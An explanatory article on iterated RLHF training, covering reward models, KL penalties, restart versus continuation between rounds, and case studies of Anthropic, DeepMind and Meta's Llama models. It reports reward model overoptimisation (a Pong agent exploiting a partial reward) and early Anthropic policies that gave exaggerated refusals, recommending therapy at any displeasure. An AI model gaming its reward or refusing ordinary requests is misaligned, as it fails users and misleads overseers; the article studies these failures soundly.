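# Repeated rounds of preference data in assistant training, and which model each round starts from

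## Training an assistant from human comparisons, round by round

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer, and RLHF turns many such choices into a training signal. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers usually take a base model, which has only learned to continue text, fine-tune it on example answers, train it on preferences, and often add reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics, whose answers a program can check.

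Preference training usually takes more than one pass, and each pass is called a round. Once training has changed the model's answers, the old comparisons cover answers it no longer gives, so the developer collects new ones and trains again. From the second round on, the developer has to decide whether to start from the same early model as before, the model the last round produced, or some blend of the two.

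### One round

A round begins with a model that can already hold a conversation, usually the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which is the base model after training on example answers. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and a person picks one. The prompt, the two answers and the pick make a preference comparison. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each turn, chose one and continued from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons, one per turn.

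The comparisons then train a reward model, usually another language model with its output layer swapped for one that gives a single number. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.) The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, ties the numbers to the picks. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 5 about 99.3%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a higher probability to the picks people made. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. The formula is also an assumption about people. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that RLHF assumes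 some hidden reward function governs the feedback people give. Real feedback is noisy, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

The last step trains the policy, which is the name for the language model that does the answering. The policy writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become likelier. If score were all that counted, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from some chosen model:

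maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ p₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer from the policy π, and p₀ is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. One estimates it by drawing answers from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under π to its probability under p₀. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and β sets how strongly it is penalized. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, the reference is often the SFT model, and implementations usually apply the score at the end of an answer but spread the penalty over its tokens.

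### Why the scores become unreliable

All the comparisons in a first round are between answers from an early model. Policy training then moves towards higher-scoring answers, and the comparisons contain few or no examples of those. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to very limited feedback combined with a neural network that has to extrapolate to everything else. Anthropic's reward models, for example, were trained only on model-written text. On one pair of answers that the researchers wrote themselves, the models scored a fluent account of US presidential elections that put the number of electors at 270 (there are 538) far above an honest "I don't know".

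Bai and colleagues also found that a reward model was less accurate on pairs in which both answers scored above some threshold, and that its accuracy kept falling as they raised the threshold. Accuracy falls because good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores, which makes the prediction close to chance. New comparisons can fix the shortage of data but will do less about the other two causes.

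In another test, they split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with both. The two scores matched early on, but after roughly 150,000 training samples the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. This is a symptom of overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. The test may well understate the problem, since two reward models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

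Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show that the error in a policy's average reward is at most C times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training data. C grows as the policy's answers move away from the answers in the comparisons. Formally, it is √(1 + χ²), where χ² is a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Suppose a certain kind of answer made up 1% of the training answers and the policy now gives it 90% of the time. Then C is about 9, and on a reward scale from 0 to 1, a training error of 0.05 could become an error of 0.45 in use. This happens when the reward model is wrong by 0.5 on the rare kind of answer and right on the rest, because such rare answers add little to the training error. The bound describes a worst case, and a reward model may well extrapolate better.

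### Several rounds and the choices they leave open

The obvious remedy is to have people compare the improved policy's answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) presents this loop as an algorithm. In each round, the previous round's policy answers a set of prompts, a judge marks the preferred answers, the new comparisons are combined in some way with the old ones, a reward model is trained on the result, and a policy is trained against that reward model. The algorithm doesn't specify how to do several of these steps, and developers do them differently.

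Methods also differ in which models generate the answers for new comparisons. Wolf and colleagues use only the latest policy. Anthropic showed its crowdworkers answers from several snapshots at once, because RLHF tends to narrow the range of a policy's answers, and using a single policy would make the data repetitive. For the same reason, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) took 20 of every 30 solutions to a problem from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*.

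In each round, a developer can train the reward model on only the newest batch of comparisons, on everything collected so far, or on a sample that keeps the total size constant. Training on everything takes more compute each round, but it may still be worthwhile because batches differ. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in commercial use, adding a batch improved the reward model's accuracy on that batch but did little for its accuracy on earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues start the reward model from the same base model in every round, whatever they do with the policy, although they also try averaging the scores or the weights of all the reward models trained so far.

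Each round has two settings for the policy, which are easy to confuse. The starting checkpoint is the saved set of weights from which the round's training begins. The reference model is the p₀ in the penalty. The policy's weights change from the starting checkpoint at the first update, but the penalty keeps comparing the policy with the reference model throughout the run. Neither has to be the model that wrote the answers being compared. In an experiment in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), for example, the best policy so far wrote four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them, and a new reward model was trained on the old and new comparisons together. Policy training then restarted from the initial model, not from the policy that had written the answers.

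A scheme like this, in which every round's policy starts from the same early checkpoint, is called a restart, while a continuation starts each round from the previous round's policy. In practice, the starting checkpoint often becomes the reference model by default. When Wolf and colleagues start a round from a blend of earlier weights, they also measure the KL penalty from that blend, so an experiment that appears to test only the starting checkpoint also tests the choice of reference model.

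The word "online" is also confusing because it has several meanings. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for any RLHF that can collect new preferences during training, in contrast to "offline" RLHF on a fixed dataset. This definition doesn't specify what happens to the model. Conventionally, online training updates one model continually as data arrive. Bai and colleagues noted that their usage differed, since they trained a new model each round on the enlarged dataset. Under their usage, developers can discard each round's policy and keep only the comparisons.

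### A fixed reference and a moving one

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and it shows what the choice of reference model does. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is the policy's average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/p₀(y)). Rearranged, this equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and the following distribution:

π*(y) = p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is π*. To get π*, multiply each of the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β), then divide by Z so that they add up to one.

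Suppose the developer runs many rounds with the same p₀. Round k has its own reward model r_k, and its ideal policy is proportional to p₀ · e^(r_k/β). This expression doesn't include the policies of earlier rounds, which affect the result only through the comparisons they helped to collect. Running ten rounds therefore doesn't let the policy move further from p₀ than running one does.

Now let the reference move to the last policy after each round. Round 1 ends at p₀ · e^(r₁/β), round 2 multiplies that by e^(r₂/β), and so on. The exponents add up, and after k rounds the ideal policy is proportional to

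p₀ · e^((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k)/β)

If the reward model stays the same throughout, the ideal policy after k rounds with a moving reference is proportional to p₀ · e^(kr/β). Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) state in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one run with the penalty cut to β/k has the same ideal policy.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the reference model finds equally likely. The better one scores 1 point higher, and β is 1. With a fixed reference, the ideal policy gives the better answer about 73% of the time, however many rounds are run. With a moving reference, the figure rises from 73% after the first round to 88%, 95%, 98% and, after the fifth, about 99.3%. Each round looks equally cautious because it applies the full penalty for departing from its own reference, but after five rounds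 the worse answer has almost disappeared.

With a moving reference, the effects of successive rounds add up, which helps if the reward model is right but also carries forward its mistakes. Suppose the first round's reward model scores the worse of two answers 1 point higher, and new comparisons lead the second round's model to score the better one 1 point higher. With a fixed reference, the ideal policy after round 2 gives the better answer 73% of the time, just as it would if the first model had been right. With a moving reference, the two rounds cancel and the policy gives the better answer only 50% of the time.

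Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the original model as the reference in every round for a related reason. They note that if the reference moves, each step is still limited, but the reward estimates come to dominate the final policy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) takes a middle course, building the ideal policy on p₀ raised to the power α times the latest policy raised to the power 1 − α. With α at one half, the better answer in the example would reach about 87% after five rounds and level off at 88%.

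Experiments so far don't settle whether it is better to keep the reference model fixed or update it each round, and the answer seems to depend on how far one can trust the reward. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for three rounds using a variant of direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The model solved 79.9% of a set of grade-school problems and 48.0% of a harder set with the reference fixed at the SFT model, and 83.9% and 51.2% with the reference updated each round. But a program checked the final answers, so the reward measured correctness, and optimising further for it was less risky than it would be with a model of people's tastes. Xiong and colleagues also warn that a weaker tie to the original model can reduce performance on tasks outside the training set.

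Ackermann and colleagues moved the reference every 200 training steps while keeping one reward model throughout. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the share of summaries that beat the human-written one rose from 62.2% with a fixed reference to 78.1% with a moving one. Under the formula alone, this gain would come from a weaker penalty, so they also ran a fixed reference with β cut to a fifth. The training reward was similar, as the formula predicts, but the judge's score was clearly higher with the moving reference. They attribute the difference to training long enough between resets for the policy to settle in regions where the reward model is more accurate. The benefit vanished for one of the four summarisation models, and on general instructions a moving reference did about as well as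 a fixed one at two model sizes and worse at the largest.

### Why the starting checkpoint matters at all

Two runs that share an ideal policy can end up in different places because the formula describes training carried to completion and doesn't include the starting checkpoint. If the reference stayed fixed and every round's optimisation ran to the end, restarting and continuing on the same reward model would produce the same policy, and the choice between them would affect only the computing bill.

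Real runs stop far short of the ideal policy. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001, and the KL divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points of score. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 0.1 points is the difference between a 50% and a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison. They thought the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. With β this small, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores just 0.01 higher, the ideal policy would favour it by about 22,000 to 1. But for much of training, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, which they took as a sign that the policy was still close to its starting point.

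When the penalty is this weak, a policy stays near an earlier model mainly because it started there and training stopped before it moved far. This is even more true when developers drop the penalty altogether, as Ackermann and colleagues report of some recent work with rule-based rewards. A policy that starts from last round's weights therefore keeps much of what that model learned, including any bad habits that an earlier reward model encouraged. A policy that starts again from the SFT model has to repeat all the progress made in earlier rounds.

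## Anthropic's 2022 assistant, retrained each week from the same model

Repeated collection of comparisons predates chat assistants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by showing people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which they preferred. Throughout training, the agent acted and learned from the current reward model, while at the same time people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. There were no separate rounds. A single policy trained from start to finish while its reward function kept changing, so the researchers chose learning algorithms that cope well with such changes.

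They also ran a version in which people compared clips only at the start of training, and it did poorly. In the video game Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so the same volley went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of what matters in the game from the early clips, and the agent maximised that part.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. Labellers picked the best of four outputs, and in some experiments they continued while the policy trained. In those experiments, the researchers trained the reward model once before policy training and 19 more times during it. Each time, they started a new reward model from the original language model and trained it for a single pass through all the labels collected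 so far. The policy kept its weights each time the reward model was retrained, and the reference model was the original language model throughout.

For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs. Fresh labels made almost no difference for continuing a passage in a positive or vividly descriptive style (50% and 52%), perhaps because these tasks needed very little data.

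In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) switched from collecting labels during training to collecting them in large batches, because training used to pause whenever the labellers fell behind. They sent out a batch, retrained on everything collected so far, and sent out another. They also kept in closer touch with the labellers, who had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor.

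When preference data is collected in batches, policy training stops and restarts, so researchers have to choose which weights each round starts from. Stiennon and colleagues list six policies that they trained by reinforcement learning over the project. Each started from a supervised model trained on human-written summaries, not from an earlier reinforcement-learning policy. The supervised model changed once, so one of the six policies started from an earlier version and five from the final one. The researchers ran the rounds informally, sampling summaries from whichever policies seemed best at the time, and thought that a simpler and more systematic approach would probably have worked as well.

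### Why Anthropic wanted new comparisons every week

Bai and colleagues adopted this method of training a policy and ran a round about once a week because of how reward models behave at high scores.

A reward model is well calibrated if the probabilities it implies match people's choices. When the gap between two scores implies an 88% chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer, they should prefer it about 88% of the time. On data like their training data, Anthropic's reward models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. Because the score is also the reward, good calibration means that a given rise in reward should make people prefer the policy's answers at a predictable rate.

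The relationship broke down at high scores, as shown by the drop in accuracy on pairs of good answers and by the test with two halves of the data. In that test, the two scores diverged at every reward model size, though larger models were more robust. Bai and colleagues attributed this to a lack of data, since the early models had produced few answers good enough to score that highly.

To collect the missing comparisons, they used a method they call iterated online RLHF. They trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its answers. Because training had pushed the policy towards high scores, these answers should fall in the range where comparisons were scarce. They then mixed the new comparisons with all the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and trained new policies against those. Crowdworkers then compared the new policies' answers, and the cycle can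 in principle continue indefinitely.

### The model every policy started from

Bai and colleagues trained a new policy in each round instead of continuing from the previous one. They write that "we retrain a new model per iteration", and in their list of limitations they describe this as retraining from scratch. Here "from scratch" means starting from a context-distilled model, as they explain in an appendix, rather than from random weights. In a footnote, they describe these context-distilled models as the initial snapshots of all their RLHF models. The one used for the main assistant had 52 billion parameters.

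Context distillation trains a model to behave as if it had just been given a certain prompt. Askell, Bai and colleagues introduced it a few months earlier in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They had found that a base model makes a passable assistant if it is first given a long prompt containing examples of good conversations. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much planning. It had 14 made-up conversations, totalling about 4,600 words, in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. None shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway.

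A prompt that long is inconvenient because it takes up more than half of the 8,192 tokens the model could read at once, and the model has to process it for every user. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would remove the need for the prompt, but it has a different effect. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given the list as a prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list instead teaches the model that such lists occur, which gives it no reason to predict 64 at the start of a new text.

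Context distillation copies the effect of reading. If C is the prompt, X is some other text and p₀ is the original model, it trains a new model p to minimise

KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) )

Distillation aims to make the new model predict the same text without the prompt as the original model does with it. Bai and colleagues placed the prompt before many passages of text. Half came from the pretraining data, and half were questions and top-rated answers from the Stack Exchange websites, formatted as conversations. They ran the plain 52-billion-parameter model over these passages and recorded its 50 most likely next tokens at each position, with their probabilities. They then trained the model on the same passages without the prompt until its probabilities matched, using 350 million tokens. The result was nearly as good as the prompted original. In a comparison run by Askell and colleagues, people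 chose the prompted model over the distilled one about 53% of the time.

Anthropic's starting checkpoint was therefore closer to a base model than are the SFT models that most developers start from. It learned how an assistant talks from 14 conversations, plus whatever the Stack Exchange answers contributed. Bai and colleagues draw this contrast with InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project that included a stage of supervised training. They regard context distillation as much more like prompting.

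The context-distilled model was also the reference model, although with β at 0.001 the penalty for diverging from it had little effect. The context-distilled model had never been trained against a reward model, so later policies could learn from the crowdworkers only through the newest reward model and the prompts used in training.

### Three tranches of comparisons

The weekly rounds came at the end of the project, after two longer periods of data collection. In the first period, crowdworkers talked only to the context-distilled model. In the second, they talked to the same model with rejection sampling. The model usually wrote 16 answers, a reward model trained on data from the first period scored them, and the crowdworker saw the best one. This improves the answers without changing the policy's weights. In the weekly rounds, crowdworkers talked to policies trained with RLHF.

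| Tranche | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | Highest-scoring of several answers from the context-distilled model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | RLHF policies, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

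In red-teaming, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of each pair. The last column gives the share of held-out comparisons in each tranche where the final reward model, trained on all three tranches, scored the preferred answer higher.

The online tranche makes up only about one in seven comparisons. Even the last reward model learned mainly from answers written by a much weaker assistant. The policies changed from week to week because a fairly small amount of new data shifted the reward.

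In the last phase, Bai and colleagues often deployed several RLHF policies at once to keep the comparisons varied. Some were snapshots from different points in the same training run, and others came from different weeks. They describe the mixture as only a partial fix for the loss of variety, but it also let them measure progress. When a crowdworker compared answers from two different models, the choice went into the training data and also counted towards a win rate between those models. The mixture was easy to run because each week's training restarted from the same model, so none of the deployed policies had to become the starting checkpoint for the next round.

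### A fault that restarting could not remove

The weekly rounds added only comparisons about helpfulness. For harmlessness, each reward model relied on the old red-teaming data, which had a weakness that retraining from the same model each week could not fix.

Early in the project, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well on red-teaming prompts. The policies' harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end of the scores in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within the usual range.

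The red-teaming data rarely contained a very good response to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of it, because crowdworkers chose the more harmful answer each time and the conversation continued from there. More data of the same kind therefore wouldn't have helped much. The researchers reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in policy training, and they planned to have crowdworkers choose the best answer in future.

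The next policy started from the context-distilled model, so it did not inherit the previous policy's habit of recommending therapy. But the comparisons behind the habit stayed in the dataset, and every new reward model was trained on them. Restarting removes faults that exist only in the previous policy's weights, not faults in the accumulated data, and the researchers could still see traces of this habit in their final model.

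### What the weekly rounds achieved

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final online policy to policies trained without the third tranche. The comparison isn't quite fair, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, because the online policy used about 20% more data and better training settings, including a reward model that could process longer conversations.

Anthropic therefore ran a test that controlled for the amount of data and the training settings. It trained one reward model on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the base tranche, and another on an equally large mixture with about 15,000 from each tranche. It then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, for helpfulness only. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from the two runs and clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

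The test is good evidence that comparisons of better answers are more useful than further comparisons of early ones. It is weaker evidence for the weekly updates, because only a third of the mixture came from RLHF policies. Another third came from rejection sampling, which could account for some or even most of the gain. The prompts also differed slightly between runs, since each run took some from its own comparisons.

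The pool of crowdworkers comparing answers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved. If so, the later tranches may have been better partly because better judges produced them, and holding the number of comparisons fixed doesn't correct for this. But crowdworkers who had done the task many times may also have drifted towards more esoteric conversations. Stiennon and colleagues had guarded against a similar problem by including comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most of their batches. The results of these comparisons stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the labellers' standards hadn't drifted. Anthropic's interface also changed. During the online phase, some crowdworkers could rewrite an answer, and their version went into the data as the preferred one. This affected less than 10% of the online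 tranche.

Both policies in the controlled test started from the context-distilled model. The test therefore compares two sets of data under restarts, and it can't show whether restarting is better or worse than continuing. Starting each week from the previous week's policy might have reached the same quality with less computation, or it might have carried forward the mistakes of the earlier reward models. Bai and colleagues list the updating of a single reward model or policy among the variations they did not explore. (Wolf and colleagues later simulated a choice of this kind.)

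The reward model's accuracies of 74%, 70% and 67% fit the idea that better answers are harder to rank. The researchers found the decline encouraging because it suggested that online training would overtake rejection sampling in the long run. But the final reward model was also wrong on a third of the newest comparisons, whose answers are most like those the next policy would give. Some of the decline may reflect the small size of the online tranche. The same reward model scored the online answers highest of the three tranches. This is encouraging but somewhat circular, since the policies that wrote them had trained against earlier reward models, so the crowdworkers' preferences are better evidence of the answers' quality.

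Those preferences also showed that the original problem remained. Crowdworkers rated the final policies more highly as training went on, but the improvement was smaller than the reward model had predicted. Much of the shortfall came from a difference between the conversations used in training and those with crowdworkers. In training, a policy writes one response at the end of a conversation that other models have already conducted, but with a crowdworker, the models under test write every response, and the conversation develops differently. When Bai and colleagues scored the actual crowdworker conversations, a good part of the discrepancy disappeared. The most likely cause of the rest is that the reward model still overrated the policy's answers after about five weeks of fresh comparisons.

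### The same scheme in a simulated house

DeepMind used a very similar procedure in the same year for agents that move around a simulated 3D house and follow spoken-style instructions. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) started with an agent that had learned by imitating recordings of people carrying out each other's requests. This agent played the same role as Anthropic's context-distilled model.

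Two five-minute episodes in a house can have so little in common that it makes no sense to ask which is better, so people instead watched a recording and marked the moments when the agent made progress or went wrong. For example, they might mark picking up the right object as positive and dropping it as negative. The reward model then learned to score the episode higher after a positive mark than before it, and lower after a negative one. Training again used Bradley and Terry's formula, but compared two moments of one episode instead of two answers.

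The team tested repeated rounds on a single task, building a tower. People asked the imitation agent for various towers in 55,000 episodes, and annotators marked the recordings. The team trained a reward model on the marks and a first agent against the reward model. They then deployed the first agent and collected another 66,000 episodes. They added these to the old ones and trained a second reward model and a second agent. Both the reward model and the agent started from the imitation agent's weights, so the second agent took no weights directly from the first.

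During reinforcement learning, the agents also continued training to imitate the human recordings. This probably helped keep them close to human behaviour, much as a KL penalty keeps a language model close to a reference model.

The first agent built towers better than the imitation agent, and the second was better still. The second agent also scored higher than human players on a set of test scenarios that people judged. However, the experiment had no equivalent of Anthropic's controlled test. The second reward model had more than twice as much data as the first, so the improvement could have come from the amount of data as much as from its freshness. The team also didn't train a second agent that continued from the first. They described the two rounds as a proof of concept and left open how performance depends on the amount of data and how best to alternate between training and collecting.

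## Llama 2 and Llama 3: five versions and six rounds

Meta has published two detailed accounts of training assistants whose weights anyone can download. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions of a chat model, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training for its successor. Like Anthropic, Meta appears to have gone back to an early model each time. But it also trained each new model on answers the previous one had written, so much of the previous model's behaviour could carry over.

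### Fourteen weeks of comparisons

Touvron and colleagues began with supervised training on 27,540 annotated examples. The model's answers were then often as good as those their annotators had written, so they stopped there and shifted their effort to preference comparisons.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and rated on a four-step scale how much better the chosen one was. The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. They totaled 1,418,091, more than eight times what Anthropic had collected, and 45% of them came in the last three batches.

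Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and retrained them as data arrived. It also trained them on public datasets, including Anthropic's. The reward models' accuracy was still rising with more data when collection ended. Like Anthropic, Meta collected comparisons of the latest model's answers before training each new version, to keep the reward models accurate on that model's answers.

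The judgements became harder as the models improved. The share of pairs that annotators rated as nearly equal rose sharply over the 14 batches. On those pairs, the final helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators only 54.7% of the time, compared with 80.7% on pairs where they rated one answer significantly better.

### What each version of Llama 2 started from

Meta named its versions RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until V4 it used only rejection sampling. Anthropic had used this method to show crowdworkers better answers, but Meta used it for training. The most recent model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the highest-scoring one. The possible gain depends on how much better the best answer is than the typical one, and this gap widens as the model writes more answers.

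After V4, Meta added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. PPO updates the model after each batch of answers, and the updated model generates the next batch. In rejection sampling, one fixed model generates all the answers before training starts.

Touvron and colleagues make their clearest statement about starting checkpoints in a passage on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. They write that they were "always starting from the base model on each new RLHF version". "Base model" probably means the pretrained Llama 2, before any assistant training, as it does in their benchmark tables. This reading fits an experiment in which they fine-tuned the pretrained model on mixtures with different amounts of safety data. It isn't certain, though, because their overview describes a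 supervised model that RLHF then refines step by step.

PPO started instead from the weights that rejection sampling had just produced, so training continued from one stage to the next within a version, even though each version began afresh. The KL penalty kept the policy close to an "original policy", but the researchers don't specify which checkpoint that was. They set its coefficient, β, to 0.005 for the two largest models and 0.01 for the others.

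Repeating the PPO stage on the 70-billion-parameter model would have taken only 18 to 37 hours, since runs lasted 200 to 400 steps and each step took about 330 seconds. Meta also saved work by doing rejection sampling only with that model and training the smaller models on its selected answers, a form of distillation.

### The version that got worse at rhyming

Up to V3, each version was trained only on answers from the version before it, so V3 was trained on answers from V2 but none from V1. The models kept improving overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. The researchers noticed this by reading its output and give no measurements. For later versions, they added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. They report that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but again give no figures.

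If V3 started from the pretrained model, the loss in rhyming more likely came from its training data than from forgetting. V3 could learn only from answers that V2 wrote and the reward model selected, so if few of those rhymed well, V3 would rhyme less well than V2. Small losses could add up as each version learned from the previous one's answers. Touvron and colleagues call the loss forgetting and cite research on neural networks that lose old skills while training on new tasks, but a V3 trained from the pretrained model would never have held what V1 and V2 learned about rhyme.

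Meta fixed the problem by restoring old answers to the dataset, which supports the explanation that a good behavior had weakened because the answers demonstrating it had dropped out. The data also explains why a bad behavior at Anthropic persisted through every restart, since the comparisons that caused it were still in the dataset.

### How much the versions improved

The researchers chose among candidate models mainly by the scores of their latest reward models, and used human evaluation only for major versions. Because this can lead to overoptimisation, they also scored the models with a more general reward model trained on public datasets, and the two sets of scores didn't diverge. The researchers suggest that updating the models regularly may have helped. Annotators also compared each new version with the previous one while collecting the next batch, which tested for lost abilities with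 no extra work.

Llama 2's win rate against ChatGPT passed 50% on both helpfulness and safety after V3, as judged by Meta's own reward models. Because these reward models might favour a model trained to score well on them, the researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge. Llama 2's advantage was smaller under GPT-4, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Human evaluators rated the two assistants almost equal. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the largest Llama 2 model won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Excluding ties, it won about 53%. The prompts differed between these evaluations, so the figures don't measure exactly how far the reward models overrated Llama 2.

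Repeated red-teaming gave a more direct measure of progress on safety. On the 7-billion-parameter model, testers at first found an average of 1.8 prompts per person per hour that drew a violating answer, and 0.45 after several rounds of testing and retraining. On average, a new candidate model resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises. Data from these exercises went into training, so some of this improvement was on prompts very similar to those the model had trained on.

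### Six rounds for Llama 3

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* sets out the same steps for each of its six rounds:

1. Annotators compare answers from recent models, and Meta trains a reward model on the comparisons, starting from the pretrained checkpoint.
2. The best model from the previous round, or the best at a particular skill, typically writes 10 to 30 answers to each prompt. The reward model picks one.
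3. Meta fine-tunes the pretrained checkpoint on the selected answers, together with synthetic examples and a small amount of material that people curated. This gives the round's SFT model.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the SFT model on preference comparisons.

Each round's supervised training therefore starts from the pretrained model, an even earlier checkpoint than Anthropic's context-distilled one. Every round repeats all of assistant training, including a supervised run of 8,500 to 9,000 steps. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power at this scale and gave better results, especially at following instructions.

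At each of the three training stages, Meta ran several experiments with different data or settings and averaged the weights of the resulting models. This averaging combined models from the same round, whereas Wolf and colleagues tested blending a new policy with an earlier round's weights. When Meta added image understanding to Llama 3, averaged models consistently did better than the best single model from the same search, and the choice of settings mattered less.

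### Old comparisons for the reward model, recent ones for DPO

In each round, the reward model trained on all the comparisons available, but DPO used mainly the latest batches. A reward model has to rank many answers to many kinds of prompt, and a judgement about which of two answers is better stays useful whichever model wrote them. Meta also had a good reason to keep everything because reward model accuracy for Llama 2 was still rising after more than a million comparisons.

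DPO trains the policy to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one in each pair. It uses only the answers in the dataset, without sampling new ones from the policy. If the policy would no longer write either answer, the pair does little to correct what it does write. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives this as the reason for using recent batches, whose answers are closer to those of the model in training.

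The restart probably doesn't undo this advantage. The policy entering DPO is not the model whose answers people compared, but it has just trained on answers from the previous round's best models, so its answers are probably similar to theirs.

For the image version of Llama 3, Meta did more to keep the preference data recent. Annotators compared answers from a pool of recent models that Meta updated weekly, and the researchers discarded older batches once they no longer resembled the current model's output, for instance after a change of pretrained model. They also updated the reference model at intervals during DPO, as a running average, instead of keeping it frozen. People preferred the results, so a moving reference helped here too.

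For both generations of Llama, the two answers in a pair usually came from different models. Touvron and colleagues did this to increase variety. For Llama 3, Meta deployed several models after each round, trained on different mixtures of data and with different strengths, such as coding. Two answers from the same model are often similar, and Meta discarded Llama 3 pairs in which annotators saw little difference, so pairing different models probably meant that it discarded fewer judgements.

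Harder prompts serve the same purpose. When a model handles an easy request well, both answers are good and the annotator's choice means little. Llama 2's annotators began with simple prompts and moved on to more complex ones. Answers to later batches of prompts got lower reward scores, which suggests that the prompts did become harder. For Llama 3, Meta made the prompts more complex after each round and targeted areas where the model was weak. Annotators could also edit the answer they had chosen, or have the model revise it. This gave a ranking of three answers, with the revised one above the two originals.

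### What survived each restart

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All batches, plus public datasets | All batches for the reward model, mainly recent ones for DPO |
| Reward model | Retrained as data arrived, starting from a chat model checkpoint | Retrained each round from the pretrained checkpoint |
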